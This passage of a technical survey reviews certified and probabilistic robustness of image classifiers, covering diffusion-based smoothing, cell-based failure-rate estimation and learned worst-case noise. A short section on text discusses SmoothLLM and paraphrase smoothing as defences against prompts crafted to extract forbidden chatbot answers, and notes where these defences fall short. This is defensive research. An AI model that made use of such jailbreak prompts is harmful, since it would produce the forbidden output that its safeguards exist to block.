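| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 37.4% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 77.8% | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 67.0% | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 25.8% | 19.0% | 13.1% |

On ImageNet, DensePure outperforms the one-step method at every radius, whichever one-step figures we use. On CIFAR-10, it clearly leads at small radii only against the rerun figures. Against the original figures, it gains nothing at a radius of 0.25 and less than two points at 0.5, which is within the sampling error for 500 images. The extra computation is easier to justify at large radii, where the noise is stronger and more clean images could plausibly have produced the noisy input.

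A weaker classifier f benefits more. When f was trained only on CIFAR-10 and σ was 0.25, DensePure raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 from 37% to 50%.

The inner vote enlarges the radius even though it adds no information about x. Suppose f assigns 60% of the reversed samples from every noisy copy of x to class A. If each noisy copy contributes one sample, A gets 60% of the votes and the radius is 0.25σ. With five samples per copy, A wins 68% of the inner votes and the radius is 0.47σ. With 41 samples, A wins about 90% and the radius is 1.3σ. This explains why Xiao and colleagues found that more steps per run improved the results with an inner vote but worsened them without one. More steps give sharper but more random images, and the inner vote averages out the randomness.

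### Why the certificate survives a poor generative model

The distance-weighted vote over real data had no usable Gaussian certificate, because the data density stays in place when the attacker moves x. DensePure avoids this problem by putting a vote that takes the data into account inside an ordinary Gaussian vote, whose noise moves with x. The outer vote's base classifier is the denoiser, the inner vote and f combined.

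Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, so it covers this combination however badly the diffusion model works. Errors in the diffusion model reduce accuracy but don't invalidate the certificates. For example, if a model trained on the wrong images turned every input into a cat, the smoothed classifier would always return "cat". Its certificates would be valid and as large as the number of samples allows, but it would misclassify every image that doesn't show a cat.

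With a perfect sampler, both parts can work well. In the two-disc example, the inner vote splits the plane along the vertical axis and the outer vote leaves that split unchanged, so every certificate on the discs is for the correct class.

The proof requires that the denoiser receives only a noisy copy of x, and that its random seeds don't depend on x. Web-scale search gives no certificate because it receives x without noise. One could add Gaussian noise to x before the search and treat the search and the vote among its results as the base classifier. The certificates would then be valid, but the features of a very noisy image might retrieve unhelpful neighbours.

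The accuracy bound is more sensitive to a poor generative model. To use it, we could fill the cells of Scheme A with generated images. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and the generated distributions assign to any set of images. On generated images, the risk of f and the separation function S(ε) can each be higher by up to τ. The bound doubles both, and returning to real images adds another τ, so for the exact vote

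R(g) ≤ 2S(ε) + 2R(f) + 5τ.

If τ is 1%, the bound rises by five percentage points. But nobody can measure τ reliably for photographs, and good-looking samples don't show that it is small. A model that only reproduced its 50,000 training images could have a τ close to 1. In practice, we have to measure the accuracy of a diffusion-based g on labelled images.

### Improvements since DensePure

One way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to adapt f to the output of the one-step denoiser. Carlini and colleagues had earlier trained f on denoised images, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* trains f on harder cases, made by starting from random noise and changing it in the direction that most increases f's error after denoising.

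The paper reports these certified accuracies on ImageNet.

| Training of f | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Randomly noised and denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hardest denoised images | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The tests used 100 images, so each figure could be off by eight or nine points. DensePure's 77.8% at a radius of 0.5 is higher, but it used a larger classifier, so the two results don't show which method is better. The extra training also requires labelled images and a classifier the defender can modify, whereas DensePure works with a fixed f.

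Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, let the diffusion model use the input x more than once. Their method starts from pure noise and, at each step, moves the emerging image slightly towards x before adding fresh noise. Each step reveals a little about x, and the more the steps reveal, the more a change to x influences the output. They limit the total with a theorem from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output reveals about its input. Each use of x through noise of standard deviation σᵢ adds 1/σᵢ² to the total, and the method stops using x once the total reaches 1/σ². Two uses with noise of 1.41σ, for example, add as much as one use with noise of σ. Because the total is limited this way, the ordinary Gaussian radius for σ applies.

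They also tested DensePure with 20 steps and fewer votes. The table shows the share of 250 ImageNet images that each method classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, 1 vote | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided by x, 5 votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

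Voting helps most when the noise is strong. Guidance by x adds about one point at the two higher noise levels, a gain too small to confirm with 250 images. At σ = 1.5, going from one inner vote to five raised DensePure's certified accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered its accuracy without certification from 58.0% to 55.2%. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that voting strengthens whichever class leads, so on difficult images it can turn a narrow lead for the wrong class into a clear win.

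*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a model directly for robustness, using the relationship between noisy and clean images. It reports better results than classical smoothing, with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need.

### Smoothing text

Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart for text, but a smoothing method can still either ignore the data distribution or follow it. SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts designed to make a chatbot give forbidden answers, randomly edits characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the outcomes. Semantic smoothing votes over versions of the prompt that a language model has rewritten, for example as paraphrases. Random edits produce misspelt text that people rarely write, much as Gaussian noise produces images that don't look like real photographs. Paraphrases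 are closer to real prompts, so they correspond to samples conditioned on the data.

Random edits work well against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. If we replace each character with probability 10%, a string of 20 characters survives intact in only 12% of the copies. An attack that uses ordinary persuasive language is harder to disrupt this way, because a sentence with a few misspellings is still understandable. A paraphrase might remove the manipulative wording, or might preserve it along with the rest of the meaning.

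Light editing gives almost no worst-case certificate. With a 10% replacement rate, a character the attacker changed appears in 90% of the copies, so it can affect nearly all the votes. To certify against even one changed character, we would need to replace more than half of the text, unless the vote was almost unanimous.

Paraphrasing has the same weakness as image retrieval, since the language model takes the attacker's text as input and a small change could affect every paraphrase. To keep a certificate, the defender would have to make the random edits first and then repair the text with the language model. The language model and the classifier would together be the base classifier, as in denoised smoothing, but the language model would have to reconstruct the prompt from fewer than half of its characters.

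## Estimating a failure rate from uniformly sampled cells

Someone deciding whether to approve a classifier for use may leave the base classifier f unsmoothed and estimate how often it will fail. One method for this also draws points uniformly from cells, so its accuracy depends on how well uniform points represent real inputs.

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in service the operational profile. It is the data distribution D for one use, and the failure rate in that use is the risk R(f). Suppose f misclassifies 1% of traffic lights by day and 10% by night. Its failure rate is 1.9% in a car that encounters a tenth of its traffic lights at night, and 5.5% in one that encounters half of them then.

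The direct way to estimate the rate is to test f on labelled inputs from the operational profile. This takes many labels if f rarely fails. To show with 95% confidence that f fails less than once in 10,000 inputs, we need about 30,000 labelled inputs with no errors. Zhao and colleagues try to get more information from each label by also testing f at many points around the labelled input.

### Adding up the cells

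If cell i receives a share wᵢ of the inputs in service, and f errs on a share λᵢ of those inputs, then

failure rate = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

This equation is exact, so any error comes from the estimates of wᵢ and λᵢ. Zhao and colleagues' running example is the square described earlier, divided into 250 × 250 cells. It comes from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility, and the points could represent red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps.

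1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that each should contain only one class.
2. Estimate each wᵢ with kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a small Gaussian bump and averages the bumps. The share of a cell is the density at its centre times its area. The bumps have a standard deviation of 0.2, chosen by cross-validation.
3. Decide the true class of each cell. If it contains labelled data, use their label. If it is empty, use the class that f returns most often at random points in the cell. If it contains both classes, set λᵢ to 1.
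4. In all other cells, draw points uniformly, run f on them and let λᵢ be the share that f gets wrong.

The sum of the products is the estimated failure rate. Adding 1.96 standard deviations gives an upper limit with 97.5% confidence. The table shows the results for this example, two other synthetic two-dimensional data sets, and two image collections. The column before the estimate shows the result with all cells weighted equally, as if the operational profile were flat.

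| Data | Cells tested | Test error | Equal weights | Estimated failure rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense synthetic data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none |

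In the running example, the estimate is higher than the equal-weight average because f makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where the data are dense.

### An upper limit below the test error

All three upper limits are lower than the test error, and for the sparse data set the limit is about a tenth of that error. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that f is robust. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.49%, even a test set of 500 points would have an error of 1.8% or more only about one time in a thousand.

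The empty cells are a likely reason for the gap. Suppose the data are spread evenly over the square and f places a straight class boundary 0.02, or five cells, too far to the left, so that it misclassifies 2% of the data. In an empty cell between the true boundary and f's boundary, f gives every point the same label, so the method treats that label as correct and records no errors. Among empty cells, the method can detect errors only in those that f's own boundary crosses.

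The upper limits are also very close to the estimates. The printed variances are consistent with these limits only if they are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit for the running example rises to 0.88%, which is still less than half of the test error.

The margin is narrow partly because Zhao and colleagues assume that the errors in all the wᵢ and λᵢ are independent. They concede that this is hard to justify and assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. One Gaussian bump is 50 times as wide as a cell, so the shares of neighbouring cells tend to be too high or too low together. If the shares of 400 equally important cells each have an error of 10%, independent errors mostly cancel and leave an error of 0.5% in the total, whereas errors that move together leave 10%.

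### Which way the shortcuts err

**Uniform inputs within a cell.** Step 4 assumes that real inputs are spread evenly within each cell. The estimate is too high if f errs in parts of the cell that contain no data. In the earlier example on a line, f makes no errors on real inputs, but this method with cells of width 1 would give it an average failure rate of 8.3%. The estimate is too low if f errs where the data are concentrated. If all the data in a cell lie on a strip covering 1% of its area, and f misclassifies exactly that strip, the cell's true error rate is 100% but the estimate is 1%. The density ratio κ limits the estimate to at most κ times the true risk, but does not limit how far it can fall below the true risk.

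If the labels and shares are correct, the method measures the probability q from the tests of smoothed classifiers. This probability bounds the risk of a uniformly smoothed g, but not the risk of f.

Using the density at a cell's centre in place of the cell's average gives too high a value at a peak and too low a value in a dip. In the running example the bumps are so much wider than the cells that this error is only about 0.003% at the peak of a bump. The bumps have a larger effect because they spread data from dense regions into sparse ones, which raises the estimate if f errs mainly in the sparse regions and lowers it if f errs mainly in the dense regions. They also put some probability outside the square, which would be about 29% for evenly spread data. This lowers the estimate unless one rescales the cells' shares to add up to one.

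For an empty cell, the method takes f's most common answer as the true label. This can only lower the estimated failure rate, since no other label would give f a lower error rate. With two classes, if f is wrong on 90% of an empty cell, the method records an error rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues assume that f does better than random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this guarantees that the most common answer is correct. With ten, it doesn't, because f could be right on 30% of a cell and return the same wrong class on 50%. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong if f has regions where it fails badly, and suggest asking people to label those regions.

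They defend the uniform assumption by arguing that inputs so close together differ only by noise, that other researchers make the same assumption, and that one can replace it when there is evidence for another distribution. They also say that a safety case would have to justify the assumption, because the real variation might be something like a change in lighting.

The assumption can fail badly for images, for example when the lighting changes. If a CIFAR-10 cell allows each of the 3072 pixel values to change by up to 0.1, brightening the whole image by 0.05 keeps it inside the cell. But independent uniform changes largely cancel, so the average brightness of a random point in the cell has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The brightened image is 48 standard deviations from the mean, so uniform sampling will in practice never produce a similar one.

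### From the square to images

Images need far too many cells, as the CIFAR-10 grid showed, so Zhao and colleagues changed the method for image data. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (8 for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and reconstructs the image from them. They divided this compressed space into cells, estimated the operational profile there, and tested only the cells with the largest shares. In each of these cells, they measured f's error rate under small pixel changes to many images.

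At the reported speeds, this took about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. Compression makes the operational profile easier to learn but doesn't reduce the number of cells in pixel space, where f has to be tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest covering, say, 99% of the operational profile and assuming that f always fails on the rest, which would raise the estimate by at most one percentage point.

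On both image collections, unlike on the synthetic data, the estimated failure rate is higher than the test error. These networks were trained in the ordinary way and handle noise badly. If the images in deployment are as clean as the test images, the test error of 8.5% is a better estimate of the failure rate on CIFAR-10 than 23.4%.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, tests a random sample of regions instead of the most common ones. It centres each region on an image reconstructed from the data set and weights the region's error rate by the estimated density there. But if the data set follows the operational profile, as the paper assumes, more of the regions already come from dense areas, so the weights count density twice.

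For example, suppose 90% of the data fall in one area and 10% in another of equal size, and f fails only in the second. The true failure rate is 10%. The first area supplies 90% of the regions, each with a weight of 0.9, and the second supplies 10%, each with a weight of 0.1, so the weighted estimate is 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2%. By this argument, the equal-weight average that Dong and colleagues report for comparison is the better estimate. On MNIST, their weighted estimate was much lower than that average.

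Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real ground vehicle that reads five kinds of traffic sign. Training on attacked images lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. For the ground vehicle, it reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

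Their list of unsolved problems includes learning the operational profile from sparse data, finding the true class of unlabelled points, and knowing how inputs are distributed within a small region. They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

### Finding rare failures

Another problem with step 4 is that, if f seldom fails, it may classify all the sampled points in a cell correctly. The estimated error rate and its variance are then both zero, even if the true rate is not. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate very small error rates with multi-level splitting, which Zhao and colleagues used for their image results.

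The method starts with, say, 10,000 random points and scores each by how far the strongest wrong class leads the right one, so the score is negative when f is correct. It keeps the highest-scoring tenth and copies those points until there are 10,000 again. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes the score below the lowest one it kept. Repeating these steps brings the points closer to failure, and each round confines them to a region a tenth as probable as the last. With 1,000 moves per point, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 120 million runs of f. Plain sampling would need about 10¹² runs to expect one failure.

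Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 requirements. Splitting found a violation of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion points missed eight. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

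If f never fails, the rounds would go on forever, so the method stops at a chosen minimum probability and reports zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss failures an attacker could find, including failures on a set with zero probability under the chosen distribution. This limitation matters even to an assessor who isn't worried about attackers. If real images lie on a thin surface inside the cell, they have zero probability under uniform sampling, so even a very precise estimate for uniform points may give no information about failures on real images.

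Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate the same kind of probability by extrapolation. They model their method on aviation, where regulators require extremely improbable failures to occur less than once in a billion operating hours. They add random noise, drawn uniformly "for simplicity", to an image a few hundred times and record the network's confidence in its strongest wrong class each time. They then fit a normal distribution to these values and use it to calculate the chance of a confident error. The recorded values were normally distributed for only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so they apply a transformation that often makes the distribution normal.

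Levy and Katz claim that a statistical test of normality guarantees sound results, but passing such a test shows only that the sample had no clear departure from normality. A tail probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, where a few hundred samples provide no evidence about the shape of the distribution.

### Robustness to a stated kind of noise

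Researchers now call the quantity that Webb and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness. For an input x with true class y, it is

P[ f(x + δ) = y ],

where δ is random noise from a stated distribution, limited to a given size. Adversarial robustness requires f to be right for every δ of that size.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 models, seven data sets, and uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian. The table shows the results for one type of network on CIFAR-10. The robustness figures cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

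| Training | Accuracy without noise | Uniform noise, size 0.03 | Uniform noise, size 0.12 | Gaussian noise, size 0.12 | Laplace noise, size 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| On attacked images | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

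The assumed noise matters a great deal. At size 0.12, the network trained with uniform noise is right 70.5% of the time if the noise in service is also uniform, but only 49.3% if it is Gaussian.

Training on attacked images gives the highest robustness in every column, and Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise. An assessor should also count the images a network gets wrong without noise. At size 0.03, the ordinary network is right on at least 0.949 × 0.976, or 92.6%, of noisy images. The same calculation gives 83.5% for the network trained on attacked images, so the network with the best robustness score may fail more often in use. At size 0.12, the order reverses, with 44.6% for the ordinary network and 79.5% for the other.

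### Learning an unfavourable distribution

An assessor rarely knows how the noise will be distributed when the classifier is in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search a permitted set of distributions for the one that makes f fail most often. If the set includes every distribution, the worst one puts all its probability on the most damaging perturbation of each image, and the measured robustness equals adversarial robustness. With a smaller set, it lies between adversarial robustness and the robustness to any fixed distribution in the set.

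Their permitted distributions are mixtures of a few Gaussians. A small network sets the weight, centre and spread of each Gaussian, and can adapt them to the image, its class or both. The method generates the noise at low resolution, enlarges it to the image's size and limits the change to each pixel value. It trains the small network to make f fail on training images, then measures how often f is right on test images with the learned noise.

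The table gives results for noise that can change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and adapts to both the image and its class. The results again include only images that f classifies correctly without noise.

| Data and network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | Strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0.0% |
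| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 0.0% |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the failure rate rises from 2.8% with uniform noise to 23.7% with learned noise. Across the twelve combinations of data and network Wang and colleagues tested, robustness was 8 to 42 percentage points lower with learned noise than with uniform noise. The gap shrinks as the noise gets smaller. At 4/255, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was right 99.7% of the time with uniform noise and 96.8% with learned noise.

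Wang and colleagues' estimate of robustness, which they describe as conservative, may be higher than the true minimum because their search may not find the worst distribution. In theory, noise that can adapt to both the image and its class should do at least as much damage as noise that adapts only to the class. But for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, robustness was 64.9% under noise adapted to the class alone and 76.3% under noise adapted to both. The true minimum for the more flexible noise must therefore be considerably lower than 76.3%.

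Learned noise can also be much too pessimistic. The method chooses it to make f fail, without using any measurements of real noise, and a camera sensor does not tend to produce the patterns that confuse a particular network. An assessor could run the cell method with both uniform and learned noise to see how much the result depends on the type of noise. If the two results differ as much as 2.8% and 23.7%, the assessor needs data on the real noise, such as repeated photographs of the same scene taken with the camera that will be used in service.
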